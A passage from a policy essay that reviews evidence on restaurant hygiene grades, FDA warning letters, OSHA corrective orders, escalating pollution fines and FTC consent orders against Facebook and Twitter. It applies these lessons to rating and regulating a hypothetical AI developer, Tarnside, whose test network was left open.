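The real figures were close to these. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, they found a fall of about a quarter using the original formula and almost none using the corrected one.

The missing term alone does not explain the whole result. Adding it while keeping all of California as the comparison shrank the estimated effect of mandatory grades by about a third, but the effect remained significant. Also counting campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, made salmonella a smaller part of the total, and the effect was no longer significant.

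### The reply and the rejoinder

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article with the same title. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the grades had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

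Two of the critics, Handan-Nader and Ho, replied the same year in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019). They quoted Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the missing term were "more trustworthy". Both sides also agreed that Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California had followed the same trend, but they disagreed about whether grades or eggs had caused it.

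The timing fits the egg explanation better than the grading one, because the decline began more than three years before the first card went up. The cards also appeared gradually, since the county had over 20,000 restaurants and inspectors visited each one once or twice a year. Any benefit should have begun in Los Angeles and spread slowly, but the original formula showed the full effect across a region of 55,000 square miles within three months. Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data and found that Los Angeles and northern California had been on different paths before grading began, so a gap between them afterwards is poor evidence about the effect of grades.

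Even without the outbreak, the cards' effect would be hard to isolate. Jin and Leslie acknowledged that media attention, political pressure and new training could also have affected hygiene in Los Angeles. The trial in Seattle and King County avoided this problem by randomising when each area got its grades. It had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in illness, and Handan-Nader and Ho report no evidence of any health benefit. The trial could have missed a much smaller benefit.

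The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and customers, so those still stand. Some evidence also suggests that kitchens really did improve. Jin and Leslie found 19 per cent fewer violations involving the building, such as broken ventilation, which an inspector would find harder to overlook than a cook's unwashed hands. The restaurants may have become somewhat cleaner without measurably changing how many people fell ill.

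### Better scores without cleaner kitchens

The average hygiene score in Los Angeles rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998, mostly because the county changed how it scored restaurants. In July 1997 it dropped a part of the inspection that relied on the inspector's overall impression, and Jin and Leslie estimated that this alone added 8.1 points. Another scoring change in March 1998 added 2.3. Anyone who followed only the published average could have mistaken these more than ten points for better hygiene.

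The grade cards seem to have changed the inspectors as well. Before 1998 the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some owners may have aimed for 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it far more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Inspectors are more tempted to do this when the grade matters more to the firm.

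A grade also depends on who gives it. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. On the Los Angeles scale, the highest average would be an A and the lowest would fall below a C. The inspectors may have visited different kinds of restaurants, but this is unlikely to explain the entire gap.

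In Tennessee, restaurants that had outbreaks had the same average score as restaurants that did not. Studies elsewhere have disagreed about this, but none of the 12 most common violations in the Tennessee data was a critical food safety hazard, which suggests one reason why a score might not reflect the danger. Adding up points can also hide a serious fault among minor ones. In Los Angeles, a restaurant lost five points for keeping food at the wrong temperature and two for a dirty toilet, so a restaurant whose only fault was the temperature of its food would still have displayed an A.

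Grading can also use up inspectors' time. In late 1998, Los Angeles began letting owners pay $161 for one extra inspection a year, so that a quickly corrected fault would not leave them with a bad grade for months. The fee covered the cost, but an authority with few qualified inspectors can't always hire more. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of New York City, concluded that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources and that differences between inspectors made the grades unreliable, according to the summary by Ho and colleagues.

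### Evidence in favour of grades

Some later research does link grades to less illness. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, compared New York City with the rest of the state. After the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state, which would add up to about 24 per cent over five years. But as in the original Los Angeles comparison, anything else that reduced salmonella in the city during those years would look like an effect of the grades.

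In *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting*, Kim, Wildey and colleagues (2022) combined a survey of American health departments with national outbreak records. Departments that posted results at the restaurant averaged 0.29 outbreaks a year per 1,000 restaurants, compared with 0.70 for those that published them online and 1.0 for those that did not publish them.

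These differences are large, but the survey can't show that posting caused them. It compared different departments at one time instead of following each one before and after it began posting results. Departments that post grades may also have more money or better staff, and the researchers did not adjust for either.

The outbreak counts also depend on how many outbreaks each department detects, often through public complaints. Kim and colleagues found that departments with more complaints recorded more outbreaks. Henderson (2022), in *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*, reported that in the original survey, departments that posted results at restaurants received 38 per cent fewer complaints than those that published only online. Fewer of their residents may have fallen ill, or fewer of those who did may have complained, in which case the departments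 would have missed outbreaks that others caught.

A later study, *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent*, tried to adjust for differences in detection. Letter grades were still associated with fewer outbreaks, but numerical scores were associated with more, and the way departments disclosed results made no significant difference. The sample was small, and it seems unlikely that letter grades would prevent food poisoning while numerical scores caused it.

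The most relevant result for repeat failures comes from San Francisco, where the review site Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that displaying the scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that were given one were less likely to receive a second. This is some evidence of specific deterrence, which the studies of pollution registers and press releases could not establish. But a second warning depended on another inspection score, so the study does not show that fewer customers fell ill.

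### Grading an AI developer

A safety rating of AI developers could likewise change customers' choices and developers' scores without reducing harm. Suppose a rating body gives Tarnside a B, and the bank says it will sign its $50 million contract only with an A-rated developer. Tarnside could earn the missing points by publishing a testing policy and appointing a safety committee, without disconnecting its test network from the internet. The rating body's staff would also know how much one more point was worth to Tarnside, so they would have the same reason to round up as the inspectors in Los Angeles.

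Diners can use an accurate hygiene grade to choose a cleaner restaurant. The victims of Tarnside's break-in had no such choice, so a grade would protect people like them only if it led Tarnside to change its tests.

It would also be hard to tell whether grades for AI developers worked. Los Angeles had hundreds of hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, and researchers still took 16 years to notice that the supposed benefit of restaurant grades had another cause. Suppose frontier developers together average ten serious incidents a year, and grading reduces that average to eight. Even if grading had no effect, about a third of years would have eight or fewer incidents by chance.

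A rating body could reduce these problems by grading developers on something closely tied to the danger, such as how many deliberately opened network connections their staff detect. It should also report critical faults separately, so that good marks for paperwork can't offset an open network in the overall grade.

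## FDA warning letters, which name a firm and demand correction

Restaurant grades put pressure on owners but leave them to decide what to fix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices, tobacco and most food, publishes warning letters that name a company and demand that it correct its violations. In each letter, the agency also warns that it may take enforcement action if the violations continue.

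A warning letter isn't binding, so it is not a corrective order. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) calls it "informal and advisory" and describes its aim as voluntary correction. The letter adds no duty beyond those the company already has under the law, and it doesn't commit FDA to act if the company ignores it. But if FDA later goes to court, it can use the letter to show that managers knew about the violations and let them continue.

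A company that receives a warning letter has several reasons to correct the problem. It has learned what FDA thinks is wrong, its customers may read about the letter, and FDA may take the company to court. Because these reasons apply together, it is hard to tell how much the publicity contributes to the company's response.

### From inspection to close-out letter

Warning letters to American manufacturers usually follow an inspection. When investigators find problems, they give the company's most senior manager a list of them, known as a Form 483. If the violations are serious enough that FDA might take enforcement action, it can then send a warning letter.

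The company usually has 15 working days to reply. In *Inside Warning Letters*, Li and Gibbs, who work at a law firm that specialises in FDA cases, explain that the reply can include plans to find the root cause, correct it and verify the correction. FDA then reviews the evidence or inspects the company again, and may send a close-out letter if it is satisfied.

If the company does not correct the violations, FDA can seize its products, seek an injunction or pursue a prosecution. An injunction case may end in a consent decree, a court-issued consent order. FDA can also skip the warning letter, for example if a violation is intentional or could injure someone. The sequence resembles responsive regulation, except that FDA publishes its request for correction before it knows whether the company will comply.

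The process is slow. Li and Gibbs analysed 3,678 letters that FDA had issued since January 2020. Adding up their averages gives this rough timetable:

| Step | Days after the inspection ends |
|---|---|
| FDA issues the warning letter | 124 |
| FDA posts the letter online | 143 |
| The company's reply is due | About 145 |
| FDA sends a close-out letter, if it sends one | 610 |

Most of the delay in publishing a warning letter occurs before FDA issues it. FDA's procedures imply that a letter should go out within 30 working days of an inspection, or about six weeks. FDA then takes an average of 19 days to post the letter, but it posted one to the company Whoop within a day in July 2025 and took 355 days to post one to Future Diagnostics Solutions.

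These delays make publicity less effective at getting companies to correct problems. Customers may keep buying a product for months without knowing that inspectors found a problem. On average, the public first sees the letter at about the time the company's reply is due, so outsiders' reactions are unlikely to explain a prompt reply. The company may still reply quickly because it knows the letter will be published.

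On the same timetable, a public letter about Tarnside's open network would appear nearly five months after the inspection. The rival that used the same contractor could run many tests in that time.

Closing a case takes even longer. Only 431 of the letters, or 11.7 per cent, had led to a close-out letter, after an average of 486 days. The other companies may still have corrected their violations, since some letters were recent and Li and Gibbs think that FDA's limited resources are partly to blame for the low rate. But a company that corrects its violations may never receive the public confirmation that reintegrative shaming calls for, which removes one reason to correct them.

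### What inspectors found when they returned

The most detailed re-inspection figures come from *FDA Warning Letters* (1999), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, FDA's parent department. It tracked the letters that six FDA district offices issued in fiscal year 1996. Almost 90 per cent of companies replied in writing within 15 days and described the corrections they planned.

FDA re-inspected almost 60 per cent of the companies, on average 278 days after the letter. It found violations at about two-thirds of those it revisited. Even so, only 1 per cent of all the companies received another warning letter, and FDA took other compliance action against 5 per cent.

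The watchdog concluded that the letters were effective, because investigators considered most of the remaining violations minor and were satisfied with the companies' progress. But the same figures show that a prompt reply is weak evidence that a company has fixed every violation. They also can't be used to calculate how often violations persisted or recurred, because the report counted these together with new ones. The re-inspected companies may not have been typical either, because FDA monitored those with a history of violations more closely.

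It is also unclear how much the letters contributed to the corrections. Companies told the watchdog that they had often fixed every problem listed on the Form 483 weeks or months before the warning letter arrived. For those companies, the inspection and the form may have been enough to prompt the corrections. A better test would compare companies that received a letter with similar companies that received only a Form 483.

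The watchdog thought publicity strengthened the letters by threatening companies' reputations and revenue. It also noted that FDA could refuse to act on applications for new medical devices, or withhold export certificates, until a company corrected its violations. The study could not separate the effect of publicity from the effect of these penalties.

Publicity was probably weaker then than it is now. Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration*, report that online posting of letters began in January 1997, after the 1996 fiscal year had ended. People could already request letters under freedom-of-information law, but a customer was much less likely to come across one. The high reply rate therefore suggests that letters can get a company's attention without wide publicity.

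The two effects would also be hard to separate using share prices. If a drug company's shares fell after a warning letter, investors might be worried about its reputation, or they might equally expect FDA to delay its next product.

Counting repeat letters has a different problem, because the count depends on FDA's willingness to write them. In a companion report, also called *FDA Warning Letters* (1999), district staff told the watchdog that headquarters was increasingly unwilling to act when a company ignored a letter, because court cases took so many resources. Some offices had come to prefer cooperating with companies. A company without a second letter may have solved its problem, or its local office may see no point in writing again.

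### Supplements still on sale six years later

Warning letters have a worse record with dietary supplements. In a 2022 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Cohen and colleagues followed up on 31 supplements after FDA sent letters about prohibited ingredients in them. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Research*, manufacturers had recalled only one. Nine were still for sale online an average of six years after the letters, and five of the nine contained at least one prohibited ingredient.

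*Supplement manufacturers often ignore FDA warning letters* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that two of the original 31 products, about 6 per cent, still contained the ingredient that had prompted the letter. These are the clearest repeat failures. Counting products with any prohibited ingredient raises the figure to 16 per cent. Neither figure reliably estimates how often the letters fail, because the sample was small and the researchers could test only products they could still buy. The 22 they could not buy may have disappeared because of the letters, gone out of fashion or returned under new names.

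Four of the nine products listed a prohibited ingredient on the label, and in one case it was the same ingredient cited in the letter. FDA could have found these violations by reading the labels, without laboratory tests.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that the letters routinely warn companies that FDA could take enforcement action without further notice if they do not stop selling the products immediately. Such a threat loses force if companies can see that others have ignored it for years. In NutraIngredients' *Study finds supplements with dodgy ingredients still for sale* (2022), Megan Olsen, a lawyer for a supplement industry group, compared the letters to speeding tickets and said they work only if the consequences are serious enough.

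Cohen and colleagues suggested that the FDA test products after sending warning letters and require recalls of any that are still adulterated. That would make the letters more like corrective orders, with an independent check and a penalty for firms that don't comply.

### Online tobacco sellers

*An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* (Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour among retailers that FDA had warned in 2020 and 2021, mostly about e-cigarettes. FDA had given them 15 days to stop selling the products it named. The researchers checked the retailers' websites at least three months after the letters.

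Of 57 retailers whose letters listed a website, ten had taken the site down or locked it with a password. Of the 47 with active sites, 20 still offered a product named in their letter and 13 did not. The researchers could not tell for the other 14, in some cases because the retailer's photo of a display case was too blurred to read. Between 43 and 72 per cent of the active sites were therefore still selling a named product.

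An earlier study of letters from 2018 found that only 16.8 per cent of online tobacco retailers had failed to correct their violations. But almost all of those letters concerned marketing or selling e-cigarettes to minors, whereas most of the later ones concerned products that lacked FDA authorisation. Removing a popular product costs a shop sales, while a shop that changes its marketing can keep its stock. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that warning letters in general have become less effective.

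The blurred photos also show how easily a seller can make a correction hard to verify. FDA's manual cautions that a company can easily restore claims it has removed from a website. A change to a test network's settings can be just as easy to undo, so an authority that checked Tarnside's network only once might miss a later fault.

### Private notices about missing trial results

The best results come from notices that FDA originally kept private. US law requires the organisers of certain clinical trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. If results seem to be missing, FDA can send the organiser a preliminary notice, or "pre-notice", that it will check again after 30 days.

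For *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) obtained 57 pre-notices about missing results through a freedom-of-information request. More than 90 per cent of the recipients had since posted the missing information. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that the median delay among those recipients was 22 days.

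There was no comparison group, but the timing makes it likely that the notices caused much of this. If the organisers would otherwise have posted their results at random times over the following two years, only about 3 per cent would have done so in the first three weeks. Nearly half of those that received a notice posted within that time.

The pre-notices were private and warned of possible prosecution and fines of more than $10,000 a day. However, FDA (2024) told campaigners that it had not pursued a fine against anyone by December 2023. The recipients complied anyway, perhaps because they learned from the notice that someone had checked their trial and would check again. That explanation would fit the finding from Australian nursing homes that compliance depended more on the chance of detection than on the punishment.

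Many organisers may also have needed only a reminder. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that missing results usually stem from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who is responsible, rather than a plan to hide bad news. If so, a private notice can work by identifying the problem.

FDA posted all its earlier pre-notices online on 4 December 2023. On the same day, FDA commissioner Califf reported in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90 per cent of over 100 pre-notices had resolved the potential violation. FDA achieved that rate before it published the pre-notices, so publication could add less than 10 percentage points.

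Publicity may have helped with some of the organisers that ignored the private notice. FDA can send them a formal notice of noncompliance, which it publishes. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the first three recipients all posted their results within a month, and Califf reported that all five cases up to December 2023 had been resolved. But a formal notice is also a finding that the organiser broke the law, which makes a fine more likely. We can't tell from these five cases whether the publicity or the legal step made the difference.

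Neither kind of notice has solved the wider problem. FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6 per cent of the trials that very probably had to report had posted no results. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. By April it had sent only 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices, according to Wicks and Clissold. An organiser that has not received a notice has little reason to expect one, which helps explain why notices work much better on their recipients than on everyone else. FDA still uses them, and sent formal notices to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

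### The advertising letters of September 2025

On 9 September 2025, President Trump ordered a crackdown on misleading drug advertising. FDA's drug centre issued 66 warning letters the same day, more than double the previous daily record for the whole agency. Most went to online pharmacies and to sellers of compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves.

FDA also sent untitled letters, which are for less serious violations and do not threaten enforcement. *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (Levy and Wicks, 2025) counted 40 of these within a week. FDA's office for prescription-drug promotion had posted four letters of either kind in the first half of the year, according to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling.

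The surge arose partly because FDA sent separate letters about similar advertisements that it would previously have grouped together, so the 40 untitled letters covered only 29 drugs. Most of the letters called the advertisements false or misleading without citing a specific section of the law or regulations. FDA complained, for instance, that scenes of happy people enjoying family activities exaggerated what a drug could do. A company could withdraw such an advertisement and still not know what it was allowed to show in the next one.

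In some of the warning letters, FDA asked companies to send corrections to the people who had seen the misleading material, through the same media where possible, so the remedy itself used publicity. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received letters about statements in a television special by Oprah Winfrey, although FDA did not allege that they had sponsored it. Correcting those statements on television would have required a broadcaster's cooperation.

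The number of letters measures FDA's activity and is weak evidence of whether advertisements improved. Nguyen and colleagues show that letters from the promotion office fell from 162 in 1998 to between 20 and 29 a year from 2002 to 2008. Much of the fall in FDA's drug letters came after a new rule required its chief lawyer to review every draft. A congressional committee found that inspectors were still seeing about as many violations as before.

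A fall in letters after 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that the crackdown had worked. A better test would compare samples of advertisements from before and after September 2025, including those of companies that received no letter. Even then, an improvement could have other causes. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA planned new advertising rules in 2026, which could also influence companies.

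### Which companies respond

Companies seem more likely to respond to a warning letter if they will need something from FDA later. A device maker that ignores one risks a delay to its next product, and it can't easily abandon its factory or its name. A supplement seller has less to lose, because supplements do not need safety and effectiveness tests before sale, as *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* explains. It may also be able to sell the same product under another name. FDA may decide that a small seller has too little stock to be worth seizing.

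This pattern is only suggestive, since the studies covered different violations, used different measures of success and did not compare the two kinds of company directly. A reputation and an approved product do not guarantee compliance. FDA warned Sprout Pharmaceuticals in 2020 about its promotion of Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. In 2025 it warned the company again, after the chief executive praised the drug on social media without mentioning its risks. FDA expressed concern that the company was promoting the drug in a similar way despite the earlier letter.

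The size of the task also matters. Posting missing trial results is a single job that anyone can check on a public website, whereas correcting a factory's procedures takes longer and inspectors must return to see whether it has worked.

Like a drug company, Tarnside has a well-known name that it can't easily discard, and lawyers who would read a warning letter closely. But unless the law requires approval before it releases a model, it needs nothing from the authority, much like a supplement seller. Tarnside would probably reply promptly to a letter, which might be enough to make it hand over an overdue incident report. Repairing its test networks is more like correcting a factory's procedures, so the authority would need to send an engineer to check the work.

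## Do corrective orders stop repeat violations?

Unlike a warning letter, a corrective order obliges a company to correct a violation. The best evidence on whether that obligation works comes from American workplaces, where safety inspectors order employers to fix hazards. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, describes OSHA's procedure. A citation sets a deadline for fixing the hazard. The employer must post the citation near the hazard and tell OSHA when the repair is complete, and employers that don't are prime candidates for another inspection. Serious violations also carry a fine.

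### Injuries after an inspection

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine (2012) and two colleagues compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, as he told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The inspected firms went on to have 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

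The random choice matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. Levine and his colleagues also measured injuries by insurance claims, which inspections give employers no new reason to record. They didn't use employers' own injury logs because inspectors often tell employers to keep better ones. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

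The study was not quite a randomised trial. The Department of Labor's review of it, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, notes that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its firms. They had to choose the comparison group from all uninspected firms, and may have included some that the agency had selected but not inspected. The department therefore rated the evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

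A larger federal study used a real lottery to decide which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises its results for 13,251 workplaces, which were included because their injury rates were two to four times the national average. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces picked for inspection by OSHA had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work than those not picked. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

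That 3 per cent understates what an inspection does, because inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces they were meant to visit. They also visited 24 per cent of the others within three years. Two rough corrections show how much this could matter:

allowing for missed visits: 3% ÷ 0.80 ≈ 4%

allowing for both: 3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5%

The second correction is only approximate, because most of the visits to the comparison group came later. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. It also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

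Inspections therefore seem to reduce injuries modestly. The orders themselves may have a larger effect, because these averages include workplaces where inspectors found little to fix. But the studies can't separate the effect of the orders from that of the fines, or from what employers learned from the inspection itself.

### Does the same violation come back?

Inspectors usually find fewer violations on a second visit. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) examined 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006. The number of violations fell by 28 to 48 per cent between the first inspection and the second, and much more slowly after that. It rose again by about 15 per cent over five years without an inspection.

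Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of inspections. Earlier research found that OSHA was more likely to return to workplaces where it had found many violations, and an unusually high count tends to be followed by a lower one. The figures also cover violations of every kind, so a plant could fix nine violations, repeat the tenth and still show a large drop.

Mendeloff and colleagues started with 23,499 inspections that had found a serious violation of at least one of 91 common rules. They then checked every inspection of the same plant over the next ten years to see whether inspectors cited the same rule again. This is close to a direct count of repeat failures, although a plant can break one rule twice for different reasons.

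OSHA's labels probably undercount repeat violations. The agency labelled 1.5 per cent of the violations it cited from 1992 to 2012 as "repeat" and about 0.4 per cent as failures to correct the original violation. For most of that period, it applied the "repeat" label only within three years of the first citation. Many later inspections were also unlikely to catch a repeat, because the inspector was responding to a complaint about something else or was a safety specialist visiting a plant whose earlier violation was a health hazard such as toxic dust.

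Across all later inspections, the typical rule had a repeat rate of 4.0 per cent. Among planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the rate was 7.6 per cent, and for a third of the rules it was above 10 per cent. Inspectors who checked for excessive dust found it again 31 per cent of the time. The rate for the general rule on machine guards was 36 per cent, but a repeat violation could involve a different machine, even if the plant had properly guarded the first one.

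Most repairs therefore seem to have lasted, but the study doesn't show how many lasted because of the order, since it included no plants without one for comparison. It is more useful as a warning about how repeat failures are measured. If an authority sent a lawyer to read Tarnside's new testing policy, it would record no repeat failure even if half the networks were open again.

### Do orders need fines?

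*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

OSHA has to fine employers for serious violations, so inspections without a penalty often found no serious hazard. Those inspections might prevent few injuries simply because there was little to fix. Comparing inspections with and without penalties therefore doesn't show that an order works only with a fine attached, because the comparison mixes the effect of paying a fine with the effect of having something important to fix.

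The evidence on the size of fines is also confusing. In planned and complaint-driven safety inspections, Mendeloff and colleagues found that repeat rates were 20 to 30 per cent higher after larger fines than after the smallest, although they had expected a large fine for breaking a rule to make employers more careful about that rule. Inspectors may have looked harder for violations that had drawn large fines the first time. But in three of the six types of inspection, repeats were 24 to 80 per cent less common when an employer's fines for its other violations totalled more than about $20,000.

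Another systematic review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but the effect of fines is uncertain. It rated the evidence low or very low quality. An authority has good reason to keep a penalty for companies that ignore an order, but this research offers little guidance on how large it should be.

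### Raising the pressure on repeat polluters

The timing of a penalty may matter as much as its size. American air-pollution regulators inspect persistent or serious offenders more often and fine them more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a draft paper (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019), describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene, a toxic chemical, in 2011 after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. Regulators classed the refinery as a "high priority violator" and doubled the fine when it had another minor release the next year. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, and regulators returned it to normal treatment in 2013.

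In the published version, Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimated that if regulators treated all violators alike and kept total fines the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep pollution at its present level, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

Escalating fines can get violations fixed while collecting less money than uniform fines. Suppose ten factories each have a fault that costs $1 million to repair. Regulators could fine each factory $50,000 and threaten a further $1.2 million if the fault remains after three months. All ten would save money by making the repair, so regulators would collect only $500,000. If every violation carried the same fine, that fine would have to exceed $1 million to make the repair worthwhile. The ten factories would then pay more than $10 million for their first violations, even though all of them were willing to fix the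 fault.

The published figures, however, come from a simulation. The researchers used seven years of data on inspections, fines and investments to estimate what plants were willing to pay to avoid regulators' attention, then calculated how the same plants would behave under other rules. This approach assumes managers weigh future costs fairly carefully. The study of Australian nursing homes gives some reason to doubt this, because neither the likelihood nor the severity of punishment predicted compliance there.

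Some of the pressure may also have come from publicity. In the draft, the researchers estimated that high priority violator status cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every three months, on top of any actual fines. They suggested that the status might damage the plant's reputation and its relationship with people nearby.

### Facebook's two orders

Orders have a worse record with large technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used long-term consent orders to police how these companies handle personal data. It does so partly because it can't fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. A consent order lets it seek a fine for the next one.

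The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook banned the company from misrepresenting how far it shared users' information with outsiders, and required it to run a "reasonable" privacy programme. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began to break the order within months. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a notice from its main privacy page that apps used by someone's friends could collect that person's data, but it continued to share the data. In 2014 it said it would stop, but the FTC alleges that some sharing went on until at least June 2018.

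The order required outside checks of Facebook's privacy programme, which the accountancy firm PwC carried out every two years. PwC judged Facebook's controls effective in its report on the period to February 2017, although Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about its users through an app. An assessor that mostly checks whether a company follows its own procedures can approve a programme that doesn't protect users.

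In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a much more detailed order. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and report any incident that exposed the data of 500 or more users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify every three months that its privacy programme met the order's requirements, and could face personal penalties for a false statement. The assessor now had to gather its own evidence and run its own tests rather than rely mainly on what managers said. JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook* notes that the company still selected the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval.

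In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken this order too. It accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on a messaging app. It also said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. A group of campaigners wrote in EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* that the FTC's attempt to rein in Meta appeared to have been "ineffective".

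This may be too harsh. The first assessor had approved a programme with serious faults, while the second found and reported faults, which is what the FTC had designed the new rules to achieve. More reported gaps could mean better checking rather than worse privacy. Outsiders can't easily tell which, or judge whether the repair was working, because the FTC blacked out much of the public document, including the details of the assessor's findings, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

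### Twitter's violation was a different failure

The FTC's 2011 order against Twitter followed two data breaches, which the agency blamed on weak security. The order banned Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. Twitter also had to maintain a security programme and have an independent auditor assess it every other year for ten years.

According to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts between May 2013 and September 2019, but did not tell them it would also use the details to target advertisements. The FTC said this affected more than 140 million users. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about $1 per affected user.

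This was legally a repeat violation because Twitter had broken the order. But the earlier failure had let intruders in, while the later one was Twitter's own decision about how to use the data. The order could have fixed the first problem completely without preventing the second, and an auditor checking for weak passwords might never have examined the advertising department's activities. Facebook's case is closer to a true repeat failure because the company again misled users about a kind of sharing that its order specifically covered.

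Both penalties also came very late. Twitter settled nine years after the conduct began, and Facebook nearly seven years after it took down its notice. By contrast, an employer that misses OSHA's repair date can expect another visit soon after. Managers can easily discount a distant fine, especially if they expect to leave before it arrives.

These two cases are evidence of how consent orders fail, but they can't show how often. They are well known because the companies broke their orders, and a company that obeyed would not have made the news.

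### Limiting what a company can sell

An authority can discourage delay by restricting a company's business until the repair is complete. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied, as SC Media's *FTC says Facebook broke terms of $5B data privacy settlement* reports. More than three years later, the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had sole authority over the settlement.

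The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a clearer power to act against Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. The FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 of the planes a month and gave it 90 days to write a plan to fix its quality problems. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the agency raised the limit to 42.

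This kind of limit has two advantages over a fine. It takes effect before anyone has proved what caused the failure, and it costs the company more the longer the repair takes, without further action by the authority. But it puts pressure on the company only if it restricts sales, and for much of 2024 Boeing was making fewer than 38 planes a month anyway, partly because of a strike. If Boeing's quality has improved, possible causes include the limit, closer inspection, new management and fear of another accident.

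A similar order could stop Tarnside from releasing new models until an outside engineer had confirmed that its test networks were sealed. Tarnside would lose revenue every week it delayed. It would also have a strong reason to press the engineer for a quick approval, so the authority, not Tarnside, should choose the engineer.

### A public list of companies under orders

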